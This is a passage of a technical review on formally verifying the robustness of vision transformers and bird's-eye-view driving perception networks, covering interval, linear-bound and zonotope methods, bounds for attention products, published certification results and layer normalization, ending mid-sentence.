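# Obstacles to verifying vision transformers and bird's-eye-view perception networks

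## What a verifier proves and what these networks compute

A neural network verifier is a program that proves that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in some set, whereas testing checks only the inputs that somebody tried. Research on verification began with small networks made of simple layers and has since moved towards the architectures that now dominate computer vision. One of these is the vision transformer, an image network built around attention, an operation that lets every part of an image influence every other part. A bird's-eye-view (BEV) perception network combines images from several cameras on a vehicle into one top-down map of the surroundings, often using transformers.

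### The robustness problem

Small, deliberately chosen changes to an image can flip a network's answer even when a person would notice no difference. Local robustness, the property that verifiers check most often, excludes this around one given image. Take an image x₀ that the network classifies correctly, and allow each pixel value to move up or down by at most ε, the perturbation radius. With ε = 1/255, each value may move by one step of 8-bit brightness. The network computes a score for every class and answers with the highest. For any rival class, the margin is

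m(x) = (score of the right class at x) − (score of the rival at x).

If the smallest margin over all images within ε of x₀ is above zero for every rival, no permitted change can alter the network's answer.

Nobody can expect to find that smallest margin exactly for a network of useful size. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that the problem is NP-hard even for a simple network, so the running time of every known exact method can become impractically long as the network grows. Verifiers therefore compute a number L that is provably no greater than the true minimum. If L is positive, the network is proven robust. If L is negative, the true minimum may have either sign, as *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out, so the network may or may not be robust. Researchers often repeat the computation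 at several radii and report the largest ε at which the proof still succeeds.

According to *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), the most important way to classify verifiers for safety is by soundness and completeness. A sound verifier never certifies a false property, and a complete one also settles every case, given enough time. The scoring of the field's annual competition reflects how seriously researchers take soundness. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample (a concrete input that breaks the property), earns nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

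A sound certificate covers only what the problem statement specifies. It holds for one image and its immediate neighbourhood, and gives no assurance about fog, a dirty lens, or the next frame of video. Bound-propagation methods also bound only the network's full-precision output, and a vehicle that runs the same network at lower precision may compute a slightly different one.

### Intervals, linear bounds and zonotopes

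Most current verifiers obtain L by bound propagation, which starts from the permitted range of the pixels and computes guaranteed bounds for the values in each layer.

The simplest version, interval arithmetic, stores a lower and an upper bound for every value. For a weighted sum, the lower bound combines the lower inputs where the weight is positive with the upper inputs where it is negative. ReLU, the activation function max(0, z), turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The whole computation takes about as much work as running the network twice, but the bounds can be loose. If x lies in [−1, 1] and a network computes x − x, the result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two operands as unrelated and returns [−2, 2]. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) shows the same failure in a tiny network with input in [0, 1], for which interval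 arithmetic returns [−1, 1]. In a real network, nearly every pixel reaches the output along many paths, so this error arises at every layer and later layers amplify it.

Linear bounds avoid the problem by storing functions instead of numbers. For each neuron, the verifier keeps two linear functions of earlier values, one that never exceeds the neuron's value and one that never falls below it. In x − x, the coefficients 1 and −1 cancel, so the bound is exactly 0. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, the basis for many methods of this kind.

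Under this scheme only the nonlinear operations need a relaxation, that is, a simpler enclosure. ReLU is the standard illustration. Suppose earlier steps have shown that its input z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the output equals z. If u ≤ 0, the output is 0. Both cases are already linear and lose nothing. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, no single line matches the function, and the verifier encloses it:

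αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the function's values at l and u. With l = −1 and u = 1, the line is (z + 1)/2, which exceeds the true output by 0.5 at z = 0. *TorchLean* (2026), a formalization of neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, states that only unstable neurons add a gap, and that the gap shrinks as l and u tighten.

The verifier then works backwards from the margin. It replaces each layer's outputs by their linear bounds in terms of the layer before, choosing the upper or the lower line according to the sign of the coefficient, until it has a linear function a·x + c of the pixels that lies below the margin everywhere in the permitted set. The smallest value of a linear function over such a set follows directly:

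L = a·x₀ + c − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …).

Each α is a free parameter, so a verifier can tune them all by gradient ascent to raise L, but this takes more computation. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) combines intervals with linear bounds because linear bounds alone, though tighter, take a lot of computation.

Zonotopes preserve the connection between values in a different way, by writing each value as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared noise variables e₁, e₂ and so on, each free to vary between −1 and 1. An x in [−1, 1] becomes e₁, its negative becomes −e₁, and their sum is 0. Additions and multiplications by fixed weights are exact. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), which describes a verifier that relies on zonotopes, lists activation functions, multiplication and division as the operations that need an approximation. For an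 unstable ReLU, Albarghouthi's rule scales the input by u/(u − l), shifts it, and adds a new noise variable to cover the error. With input e₁, the output is 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂. This ranges over [−0.5, 1], so it includes negative values that ReLU can never produce, but it still shows that the output rises with e₁.

The methods give different bounds for the slightly harder expression x − ReLU(x), again for x in [−1, 1]. Its true range is [−1, 0]. Intervals give [−2, 1]. The zonotope gives −0.25 + 0.5e₁ − 0.25e₂, which is [−1, 0.5]. Linear bounds give exactly [−1, 0] if α = 1, but [−1, 1] if α = 0, so the slope of a single line can determine whether a proof succeeds.

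### Branch and bound

When L is negative, a verifier can split the problem and bound each part separately. In the example above, it can split the range of x at zero. For x ≥ 0, ReLU(x) is x and the difference is 0. For x < 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and the difference is x. Neither half contains an unstable neuron, so linear bounds and zonotopes both recover the exact range.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) describes the general procedure, in which the verifier splits either the input set or the sign of an unstable neuron and computes bounds for each subproblem. It certifies the property once it has verified every subproblem, and refutes it as soon as one yields a counterexample. The method is complete for ReLU networks because a finite number of splits removes every unstable neuron, but thirty unstable neurons already allow more than a billion combinations of signs. *Neural Network Verification using Partial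 Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes a search tree that grows exponentially, which verifiers limit with tighter bounds and heuristics for choosing the next split.

Splitting also adds constraints that early bound propagation could not use. For example, if x and y both lie in [−1, 1] and a split establishes that x − y ≥ 0, then y − x is at most 0, but plain linear bounds still allow it to reach 2. Wang and colleagues included these constraints in the linear bounds by giving each split neuron an adjustable multiplier β, which avoids the need for a slow linear-programming solver. On a common image benchmark, this reduced verification time by up to three orders of magnitude compared with the older solver-based approach.

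The leading tools still use these ideas. α,β-CROWN, which placed first in the 2025 competition, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. PyRAT and CORA, which placed third and fourth, combine zonotopes with splitting. Splitting a ReLU's range at zero leaves two straight lines, which can be bounded exactly. Transformers use smooth functions such as the exponential, which are curved everywhere, so splitting narrows the gap between the function and its bounds but never closes it.

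### What a vision transformer computes

A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches. For example, a 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 patches gives 196 patches. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, called a token, and the network adds to it a vector that encodes the patch's position. The tokens then pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network.

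In the attention layer, three linear maps produce a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ from every token i. For each pair of tokens the layer computes a score, with d the length of the query and key vectors:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d.

Softmax turns the scores of one query into positive weights that add up to 1:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢₙ)).

The output for token i is the weighted sum of all the values:

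oᵢ = aᵢ₁v₁ + … + aᵢₙvₙ.

With 196 tokens this makes 38,416 scores, and a layer normally runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel.

A residual connection then adds the layer's input to its output, giving the token tᵢ + oᵢ. The feed-forward block applies two linear maps with a nonlinear activation between them to each token separately, and a second residual connection follows. Most designs also apply layer normalization to the tokens before the attention layer and before the feed-forward block. After the last block, a linear map turns either a special class token or the average of all tokens into class scores.

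The linear maps pose no new difficulty for a verifier, but the attention score does. An ordinary layer multiplies a varying input by a fixed weight, whereas the score multiplies a query by a key, and both depend on the image. Softmax then applies exponentials and a division, and the resulting weights multiply the values, which also depend on the image. Shi and colleagues, who presented their method as the first for verifying transformers, called this difficulty "cross-nonlinearity". They also had to handle the dependence of every output position on every input position. The architecture therefore builds in dependence between values, which interval arithmetic handles poorly even in x − x. A change to one pixel affects an attention output through the query, the key, the value and the residual path at once, and bounds that don't track their common origin treat these as four separate disturbances.

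### From several cameras to one map

A camera records the direction from which light arrives but not how far it has travelled, so each pixel corresponds to a ray through the scene, but path planning needs positions in metres. The parking displays in many cars convert pixels to positions by assuming that the ground is flat, which badly distorts anything upright. *Multi-camera Bird's Eye View Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Unger, Gosala and colleagues, 2023) reviews the networks that learn the conversion from data and divides a typical one into an image encoder, a transformation module and a task-specific head.

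*CycleBEV* (2026) describes the same pipeline as a sequence of arrays. An image backbone, often a standard convolutional network, turns each camera's image into a smaller grid of feature vectors. The view transformation combines the features from all cameras into a single BEV grid, where each cell holds one feature vector for a patch of ground. From this grid, the task head computes either a category for every cell (road, vehicle, pavement) or a list of three-dimensional boxes around objects.

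The view transformation, which image classifiers lack, has two main designs. *FlashBEV* (Yokokawa and Kasahara, 2026) calls them splatting, which scatters image features forward into the map, and sampling, which gathers image features for each map cell. Lift-Splat-Shoot splats features using predicted depth, while BEVFormer gathers them by attention. A BEV network therefore need not contain a transformer, but one that does may have it in the backbone, the view transformation or the head.

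These networks have much larger inputs and outputs than the usual examples in the verification literature. Several of the networks that Unger and colleagues survey use a grid of 200 × 200 cells, each half a metre wide, which covers 100 m × 100 m and leaves a pedestrian smaller than one cell. Input images range from 128 × 352 to 900 × 1600 pixels per camera. With the six cameras of nuScenes, the dataset most of this research uses, the larger size gives about 25.9 million input values. A segmentation head also has a margin to verify in each of 40,000 cells, rather than a single correct class to compare with a few others, and someone has to decide which changes to the map count as a failure.

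### Which driving systems use such networks

In 2023, Unger and colleagues described BEV perception as still making its way into industry. The survey *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025) called it a mainstream paradigm in autonomous driving, which is a judgement about the field rather than a count of vehicles.

The most specific published case is Autoware, an open-source system for automated driving. According to Autoware's *From BEVDet to BEVFormer* (2025), the company MulticoreWare has integrated BEVDet and the transformer BEVFormer into the system's camera-first perception. Plus, a developer of driving software, advertises a transformer-based bird's-eye-view product for supervised assistance in cities and for Level 3 assistance on motorways, where the car drives itself under set conditions. Elektroniknet's *Wenn KI-Modelle und Hardware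 zusammenwachsen* (July 2026) reports that Bosch and Texas Instruments demonstrated bird's-eye-view perception for driver assistance at the embedded world 2026 trade fair, though such a demonstration is still some way from a production car.

Sony Honda Mobility has been unusually open for a carmaker about its transformer models. In *Moving Beyond Perception*, Suto (2025), who manages the company's AI model development, writes that these models began at a tenth of the efficiency of convolutional networks on the car's chip. Work with Qualcomm raised their efficiency fivefold, enough to run large models in real time in the AFEELA 1's driver assistance. These figures date from development, when the company was preparing for its first US deliveries in 2026. The transformers Suto describes link lanes to the traffic lights that govern them, across cameras and lidar, and he does not mention a BEV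 grid. The evidence for the Chinese carmaker NIO is thinner. In *Rise of artificial intelligence in the Chinese automotive industry*, Selgas-Cors (2026) reports at second hand that NIO uses a transformer to anticipate traffic flow and pedestrian behaviour, a prediction task that comes after perception.

The rest has to be inferred from hardware. Mercedes-Benz's MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO uses ten cameras and has been available in China since late 2025, according to the trade fair IAA Mobility. Mobileye (2026) estimates that it will deliver more than 19 million of its Surround driver-assistance systems. BEV networks are designed to merge many camera views into one map, so it is reasonable to guess that systems like these contain one. But neither announcement identifies the network, and none of the statements above documents a BEV transformer in a car that customers can buy. This is weak evidence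 that no such car exists, since a press release has little reason to describe a network's layers. To judge whether a driving network could be verified, one has to start from published research architectures and assume that production networks resemble them.

### What a failed certificate means

Suppose a verifier computes L = −0.5 for two networks on the same image. The first network's true smallest margin is +0.4, so no permitted change can make it answer wrongly, and L is negative only because the relaxations are loose. The second network's true smallest margin is −0.1, so some permitted image makes it answer wrongly. L alone cannot distinguish these two cases. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls the first outcome a false alarm, meaning that the relaxed problem contains a "counterexample" that the real network would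 handle correctly.

Telling the two networks apart takes further work. Tighter bounds or more splitting may lift L above zero, which proves the first network robust. A search for an actual misclassified image, usually by following the network's gradients, may show that the second is not robust. Some tools in the competition begin with this search because a counterexample settles the question immediately. If neither method succeeds, the network's robustness remains unknown.

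Published results on a test set therefore give robustness as a range. Suppose a verifier certifies 40% of the images and 60% withstand every attack tried, with misclassified images counted as failures in both figures. The true robust share is then between 40% and 60%. For the 20% of images that withstand the attacks but are not certified, nobody knows whether the network is fragile or the verifier is too loose to prove it robust.

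## Language transformers, 2020 to 2026: bounding the product of two uncertain values

Researchers verified transformers on text before they verified them on images, starting with small models that classify a short review as positive or negative. Each word enters such a model as an embedding, a vector of a few hundred numbers, so a verifier can treat a word much as it would treat a patch of pixels. It lets the vector change by up to ε and checks whether the classification can change. Researchers measure the change to the vector with three norms. The ℓ∞ norm, also used for changes in pixel brightness, is the largest absolute change to any one entry. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to the entries.

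Much of the effort since 2020 has gone into bounding the product of a query entry and a key entry. This product is bilinear, meaning that both factors vary with the input. Its graph is a saddle, so a verifier needs planes to bound it instead of the straight lines that enclose a ReLU.

### Two planes for one product

Take one query entry q and one key entry k, and suppose that earlier steps have shown that q lies between qL and qU and k between kL and kU. Then q − qL and kU − k are both at least zero, and so is their product. Multiplying it out gives an upper bound:

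qk ≤ kU·q + qL·k − qL·kU.

The right-hand side is a plane over the box of possible values, which is the form that linear bound propagation needs. The plane's error is exactly (kU − k)(q − qL), which is zero along two edges of the box and largest at the corner where q = qU and k = kL. There it equals the product of the two interval widths, (qU − qL)(kU − kL).

The inequality (qU − q)(k − kL) ≥ 0 gives a second upper plane, kL·q + qU·k − qU·kL, whose error is largest at the opposite corner. Two lower planes follow in the same way. In 2020, Shi and colleagues used the first upper plane and its lower counterpart for every product. They proved that no other plane has a smaller average error over the box, and noticed that the second upper plane has the same average error as the first.

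The two planes tie on average but can differ in particular cases. For example, if q lies in [−1.1, −0.9] and k in [0.9, 1.1], the largest possible product is −0.81, at q = −0.9 and k = 0.9. At that point the first plane, 1.1q − 1.1k + 1.21, gives −0.77, which is too high by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The second plane, 0.9q − 0.9k + 0.81, gives exactly −0.81.

A verifier that could use whichever plane is lower at each point would do much better. Let s and t, both between 0 and 1, mark how far q and k have moved along their intervals. In units of the product of the widths, the first plane's error is s(1 − t) and the second's is (1 − s)t. The first error minus the second is s − t, so the first plane is lower where s < t. Its error there is at most s(1 − s), which never exceeds a quarter. By symmetry, the same limit holds for the second plane where t < s. The error of the lower plane is therefore at most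 a quarter of the product of the widths, reached only at the centre of the box. No concave upper bound can improve on the pair, because each plane equals the true product at three corners and a concave bound must stay on or above the triangle through those three points.

An attention score adds up many such products. If a query and a key have 64 entries each, and every entry has an interval of width 0.2, a single plane per product can overshoot by up to 0.04 per product and 2.56 on the sum. The score divides the sum by √64 = 8, so its overshoot is at most 0.32. Reaching that maximum requires every query entry to be at the top of its interval and every key entry at the bottom. Using the better plane at every point lowers the limits to 0.64 on the sum and 0.08 on the score. Softmax takes the exponential of the score, and an overshoot of 0.32 inflates that exponential by 38%. The overshoot in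 the score grows with the product of the two interval widths, so doubling both widths quadruples it.

Taking the lower of two planes at each point gives a bent surface, which bound propagation cannot carry through the following layers as a single linear function. Keeping both planes for every product doubles the number of combinations with each multiplication. Shi and colleagues therefore chose one plane in advance, and the refinements of 2026 mostly improve that choice.

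### Forward through attention, backward elsewhere

The 2020 method uses the product planes three times in each attention layer, for the scores, the division inside softmax, and the weighted sum of the values. The corner argument does not work for division, because the largest violation of a candidate plane can occur in the middle of the box. Shi and colleagues therefore bound the reciprocal of the denominator first, then bound its product with the numerator. They bound the exponential above with a chord and below with a tangent that stays positive, since the reciprocal would otherwise have no finite bound.

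The usual backward pass also requires a lot of computation in a transformer because every token depends on all the others. For n tokens and m sub-layers (counting each attention, linear map and activation separately), a fully backward pass needs on the order of m²n² coefficient matrices.

Shi and colleagues avoid this by computing the bounds for attention in a forward pass. The bounds on queries, keys and values are already linear functions of the perturbed words, so the method combines them into linear bounds on the attention output and stores the result. When a backward pass from a later layer reaches an attention layer, it substitutes the stored bounds and skips the earlier layers. All other operations treat each token separately, so the backward pass through them follows one token at a time. The count drops to the order of m²n.

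Using only forward passes would take even less computation but give looser bounds. A forward pass keeps an upper and a lower linear function for each value, and every weighted sum multiplies the difference between their slopes by the absolute values of the weights, so the differences only add up. A backward pass combines the signed weights first, so positive and negative contributions can cancel, as in x − x. Shi and colleagues measured this trade-off on models with a quarter of their usual width. The table gives the average ℓ2 radius that each variant certified when one word could change, and the computing time on a graphics card of that period. SST is a set of film reviews and Yelp a set of business reviews.

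| Variant | Yelp radius | Yelp time | SST radius | SST time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward everywhere | 0.599 | 12.4 s | 0.366 | 12.6 s |
| Backward everywhere | 0.947 | 140.4 s | 0.439 | 178.8 s |
| Forward in attention only | 0.946 | 26.0 s | 0.439 | 24.3 s |

The mixed variant lost almost nothing in these tests, but its saving depends on an assumption that suits text better than images. The forward bounds store coefficients only for the perturbed words, and Shi and colleagues assume that an attacker who wants to go unnoticed changes few words. A pixel perturbation reaches every patch, so a vision transformer would need coefficients for all 196 tokens of a standard image, and much of the saving would probably disappear.

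### What the first verifier certified

In their main 2020 experiments, Shi and colleagues trained models from scratch with one to three layers, four attention heads and token vectors of 256 entries. They left out the division by the standard deviation in layer normalization because it loosened the bounds. They did not attempt BERT, a large pretrained language model, because they judged it too hard to verify tightly with the techniques of the time.

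For each model they took ten correctly classified sentences, perturbed one word at a time, and searched for the largest radius they could certify. To see how much larger that radius could be, they also searched the whole vocabulary for the nearest word that changes the model's answer. No verifier can certify a radius beyond that distance. The table gives averages for the ℓ2 norm.

| Dataset and layers | Interval arithmetic | Planar bounds | Nearest word that flips the answer | Planar bounds as share of that distance |
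|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| Yelp, 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
| Yelp, 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% |
| SST, 1 | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 | 69% |
| SST, 2 | 0.00000038 | 0.315 | 0.628 | 50% |
| SST, 3 | 0.00000000067 | 0.173 | 0.590 | 29% |

The radius certified by interval arithmetic shrinks by a factor of several hundred to more than a thousand with each added layer, and is too small to be useful even with one layer. The planar bounds certify far larger radii, but these also shrink quickly. On Yelp, the nearest word that flips the answer stays about equally far away as the model gets deeper, while the certified radius falls almost sevenfold. Most of this fall is probably due to looser bounds and not a more fragile model, though a vector between real words might flip the answer at a shorter distance, and the vocabulary search would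 miss it. The ℓ∞ results are worse, with the share on Yelp falling from 27% for one layer to 3% for three. When two words could change at once, in sentences of at most 16 words, the three-layer Yelp model had an average certified ℓ2 radius of 0.035.

The decline follows from the error formula. A loose bound on one layer's scores widens the intervals of that layer's outputs. The next layer computes its queries and keys from these outputs, so their intervals are wider too, and its plane errors grow with the product of the two widths. The widening therefore compounds from layer to layer, even if each layer's relaxation is reasonable on its own.

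Loose bounds can still help identify the words that matter most to a model. Shi and colleagues ranked the words of 100 SST sentences by certified radius, assuming that a model tolerates less change in more important words. They then scored each word from 0 to 2 by how far its human-assigned sentiment was from neutral. The words with the smallest radius averaged 0.57, and those with the largest averaged 0.01. Ranking by gradients, which measure sensitivity only very close to the original sentence, gave averages of 0.47 for the words ranked most important and 0.40 for those ranked least important.

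The meaning of a certified radius is less clear for language. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) points out that moving an embedding only represents replacing a word. The certificate does not cover inserting, deleting or reordering words, though someone editing a review may well do any of these.

### Zonotopes for attention

*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) then replaced planes with zonotopes. Its verifier, DeepT, has zonotope rules for both the dot product and softmax. DeepT also extends the zonotope itself, because the independent noise variables of an ordinary zonotope match an ℓ∞ perturbation but fit the other norms badly. Suppose a value is the sum of 256 embedding entries, and the change to the embedding has norm at most 1. If a verifier encloses the permitted changes in a box, the sum can move by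 256, but the true limit is 16 under the ℓ2 norm and 1 under ℓ1. DeepT's multi-norm zonotope is built for ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations, so the verifier can leave out the corners of the box.

To multiply two zonotopes, write q = q₀ + a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + … and k = k₀ + b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + …, with shared noise variables. The product has three parts:

- the constant q₀k₀
- a linear part, in which each eᵢ has the coefficient q₀bᵢ + k₀aᵢ
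- a remainder made of terms aᵢbⱼeᵢeⱼ

The constant and linear parts already form a zonotope, with no approximation. The remainder contains products of noise variables, which a zonotope cannot represent, so a verifier has to enclose it using a new noise variable.

There is a quick rule and a careful rule for bounding the remainder. The quick rule multiplies the sum of the absolute values of the a-coefficients by the same sum for the b-coefficients, and bounds the remainder by plus and minus the result. Its computation grows linearly with the number of noise variables. The careful rule adds the coefficients of each eᵢeⱼ across the whole dot product before taking absolute values, so that they can cancel, and uses the fact that eᵢ² is never negative. Its computation grows with the square of the number of variables. When q and k are both equal to e₁, the quick rule gives the range [−1, 1] and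 the careful rule gives the true range, [0, 1].

For a single product with ℓ∞ noise, even the quick rule has a smaller worst-case error than the planes of 2020. Its upper bound is the plane halfway between the two upper planes, so its worst-case error is half the product of the widths. In the example with 64 entries, this lowers the upper limit on the score's overshoot from 0.32 to 0.16.

Zonotopes also make it easy to use the fact that the softmax weights for one query add up to 1, which separate bounds ignore. Suppose two weights are 0.5 + 0.2e₁ and 0.5 + 0.2e₂, and both multiply a value of 5. If the weights vary independently, the output can range from 3 to 7. Their sum is 1 + 0.2(e₁ + e₂), and requiring it to equal 1 forces e₂ = −e₁, so the output is exactly 5. In longer sums, the constraint links many noise variables and narrows their ranges without fixing any of them.

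The careful product rule becomes very slow after a few layers because the number of variables grows quickly. Every enclosed remainder, exponential and reciprocal adds one, and a network with four attention heads computes 4,096 scores in each layer for a 32-word sentence. To limit this growth, a verifier can keep the variables with the largest coefficients. For each stored value, it replaces the rest with one new variable whose coefficient is the sum of the absolute values of the discarded coefficients. The bounds remain sound because the new variable covers every combination of those it replaces. But if two values shared a discarded variable, the verifier treats its contributions to them as unrelated, so they can no longer cancel.

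*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* reports average certified radii 28 times larger than the previous state of the art. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, say that the zonotope method certifies no more than the backward method of 2020 and that its real advantage is speed. Both statements can be true if the 28-fold gain is over the mixed forward-and-backward variant and Huang and colleagues compare with the fully backward one. Shi and colleagues found the two variants nearly equal, but on narrow models, and the forward shortcut may well lose more precision in deeper ones. In any case, the 28-fold gain is relative to the methods of 2021.

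Bonaert and colleagues also used DeepT to certify long sentences against an attacker who can replace every word with any of its synonyms, which is closer to an actual attack on text. A ten-word sentence with four choices for each word has over a million variants, and a verifier can enclose them all in one set instead of running the model on each. Bonaert and colleagues report a high success rate on sentences for which checking every variant would take 100 to 1,000 times longer.

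### Tuning the planes

At the AAAI conference in January 2026, Huang and colleagues presented a method that returns to the two planes and starts from a weakness in the 2020 proof. The proof minimizes the average error over the box, but a certificate depends on the error at the input where the margin is smallest, which is not known in advance. They also observed that every mixture of the two planes, such as 30% of one and 70% of the other, has the same average error as either plane alone, so the average gives no reason to prefer any of them.

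The choice of lower plane can matter a great deal. Suppose a query entry and a key entry both equal an input x, which ranges over [−1, 1]. Their product is x², which is never negative. The lower plane of 2020 becomes −2x − 1, which drops to −3 at x = 1. The other lower plane, 2x − 1, drops to −3 at x = −1. Both are looser here than interval arithmetic, which gives a lower bound of −1. An equal mixture of the two planes is −1 everywhere, which matches interval arithmetic.

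Huang and colleagues attach an adjustable mixing weight to the upper and the lower bound of each product. They tune all the weights by gradient steps to raise the lower bound on the final margin, much as verifiers of ordinary networks tune the slope α of each ReLU. Their second family of bounds starts from a curved, concave upper bound on each product that touches the true product at the corners of the box. Any plane tangent to this surface is also a valid upper bound, and the verifier tunes the point of contact. The following table compares the options for a single product, with errors given as fractions of the product of the two widths.

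| Upper bound on qk | Largest error | Average error | Linear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the two planes | 1 | 1/4 | yes |
| Equal mixture of the planes | 1/2 | 1/4 | yes |
| Curved bound of Huang and colleagues | 1/4 | 1/6 | no |
| Lower of the two planes at each point | 1/4 | 1/12 | no |

In theory, the tangent planes look like the weaker family. The two planes together already form the tightest concave bound, so for every tangent to the curve, some mixture of the two planes lies on or below it across the whole box. If tangents work better in practice, it must be because they are easier to tune or interact better with the relaxations around them.

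Huang and colleagues report that their approach verified 85% of the instances that existing methods could not, and that its advantage over the 2020 planes grew with network depth. The 85% is not an overall certified rate, because it excludes instances the older methods could already verify. The difficulty of the remaining instances depends on the radius chosen for the test, and a radius only slightly too large for the older bounds is easy for a newer method to verify.

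Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, arrived at the same mixtures from a different direction. Their method, BuFFeT, begins with the bent surface formed by the lower of the two planes. If U₁ and U₂ are the upper planes, then

min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂).

The only nonlinear part is now a ReLU, for which verifiers have had good relaxations for years. Replacing the ReLU with its linear lower bound, α times its input, gives (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂. This is the 2020 plane when α = 0 and the second plane when α = 1, and any α in between also gives a sound bound.

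BuFFeT comes in two versions. The rule-based version sets α to 0 or 1 according to whether the range of the ReLU's input extends further below zero or above it, a policy borrowed from the verification of ordinary networks. Liu and colleagues compute that range from the intervals of q and k, but their formula always gives a range from minus to plus the product of the widths, so the two sides always tie. The version's results do differ from those of the fixed planes, so the program presumably uses ranges that also reflect how q and k vary together. The other version tunes every α with Adam, a gradient-based optimizer, and stops as soon as the margin's lower bound becomes positive.

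Liu and colleagues tested ten models. Eight were standard transformers with one, two, three or six layers, eight heads and vectors of 512 entries, trained on SST or Yelp. Like the models of 2020, these eight leave the variance out of their normalization. The other two were versions of TinyBERT, a compressed, four-layer form of BERT. Liu and colleagues ran 140 tasks on each model, each allowing one word to change under the ℓ1 norm, and compared their results with those of the mixed forward-and-backward method of Shi and colleagues.

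For one-layer models the gains were small or absent. For six-layer models, the rule-based version certified radii up to 1.8 times larger than the 2020 method, and the tuned version up to 3.6 times larger. On TinyBERT the best gain was about 2.7 times. These are the largest improvements on individual tasks, not averages, though most tasks did improve. The rule-based version did worse than the 2020 planes in a few cases, and the tuned version did so only once, on a three-layer Yelp model. Starting the search from the 2020 planes, which Liu and colleagues suggest as future work, would remove that risk as long as the program keeps the best bound it has found.

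The tuned version's gains require more computing time. The table shows the average seconds per SST task on two A6000 graphics cards.

| SST model | 2020 planes | Rule-based BuFFeT | Tuned BuFFeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.77 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 101.72 |
| 6 layers | 11.38 | 12.57 | 973.50 |
| TinyBERT, 4 layers | 4.30 | 5.27 | 281.07 |

Across all ten models, tuning the planes takes about 34 to 97 times as long as using fixed ones. The ratio does not rise with depth, because each tuning step takes about as long as one ordinary pass and the number of steps stays roughly stable. But an ordinary pass is about ten times slower with six layers than with three, and the tuned version takes 16 minutes for one perturbed word in a six-layer model. In one Yelp example, the fixed planes gave a negative margin, and tuning needed around 800 steps to make it positive.

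Liu and colleagues did not include DeepT in their experiments, so BuFFeT's gains and run times do not show how it compares with zonotopes. If DeepT's 28-fold improvement was over the same mixed method, the zonotopes of 2021 might still certify more on deep models than the tuned planes of 2026. This is a guess, because the two sets of experiments used different models and norms.

Better planes do not reduce the other sources of looseness. In a smaller experiment on the three-layer SST model, Liu and colleagues fixed the radius and compared lower bounds on the margin. Tuned planes improved the bound by 0.46% relative to the 2020 method, a tighter softmax relaxation by another group improved it by 1.18%, and the two together improved it by 1.61%. At this depth, the product accounted for less of the recoverable looseness than softmax did. All three improvements are small, which fits the modest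 gains of BuFFeT on shallow models.

Liu and colleagues also concede that a ball around a word's embedding may contain few words that anyone would use, and that this is a flaw in their own problem definition. They see their method as a component for verification pipelines that describe realistic word changes more carefully. The problem is less serious for images, because every point in the ball is a picture that a camera could in principle record, apart from the rounding of pixel values.

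*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses polynomial zonotopes instead of replacing the product with planes. Polynomial zonotopes store products of noise variables as separate terms, so the query-key product stays exact, and e₁² remains e₁² instead of becoming a new unknown. Softmax and layer normalization still need enclosures, which add independent noise. The main synthetic tests used a two-layer encoder with eight-entry token vectors and 1,218 parameters, far smaller than even the models of 2020. A likely reason for using such a small model is the size of the representation. If one word's 256-entry vector can vary freely, a single score can have up to 32,896 different quadratic terms, and multiplying by the values raises the degree again.

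## Layer normalization: why certified transformers often replace it

Better planes for the query-key product help only if the queries and keys already have narrow ranges. In a standard transformer, those ranges depend on layer normalization, which rescales each token so that its entries have mean zero and a typical size of one. This keeps values from growing or shrinking from layer to layer. The rescaling divides by a quantity that depends on the input, and most of the language models in the 2020 and 2026 experiments omit that division.

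### The formula and a four-entry example

For a token x with d entries, layer normalization computes the mean μ of the entries and their root mean square deviation from it:

σ = √( ((x₁ − μ)² + … + (x_d − μ)²)/d + c ).

The smoothing constant c is a tiny positive number that prevents division by zero. The output is

yᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − μ)/σ + bᵢ,

where training sets the gain wᵢ and the bias bᵢ, which then stay fixed. Subtracting the mean and applying the gain and bias are linear operations, so linear bounds and zonotopes carry them through exactly. The division is harder because σ depends on every entry of the token, including the one being divided. A verifier that follows the formula step by step has to relax the squares, the square root, the reciprocal and the final product.

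Take x = (1, −1, 1, −1), with no gain, bias or smoothing constant. The mean is 0 and σ is 1, so the output equals the input. Now let each entry vary by 0.5 in either direction. The first centred entry is

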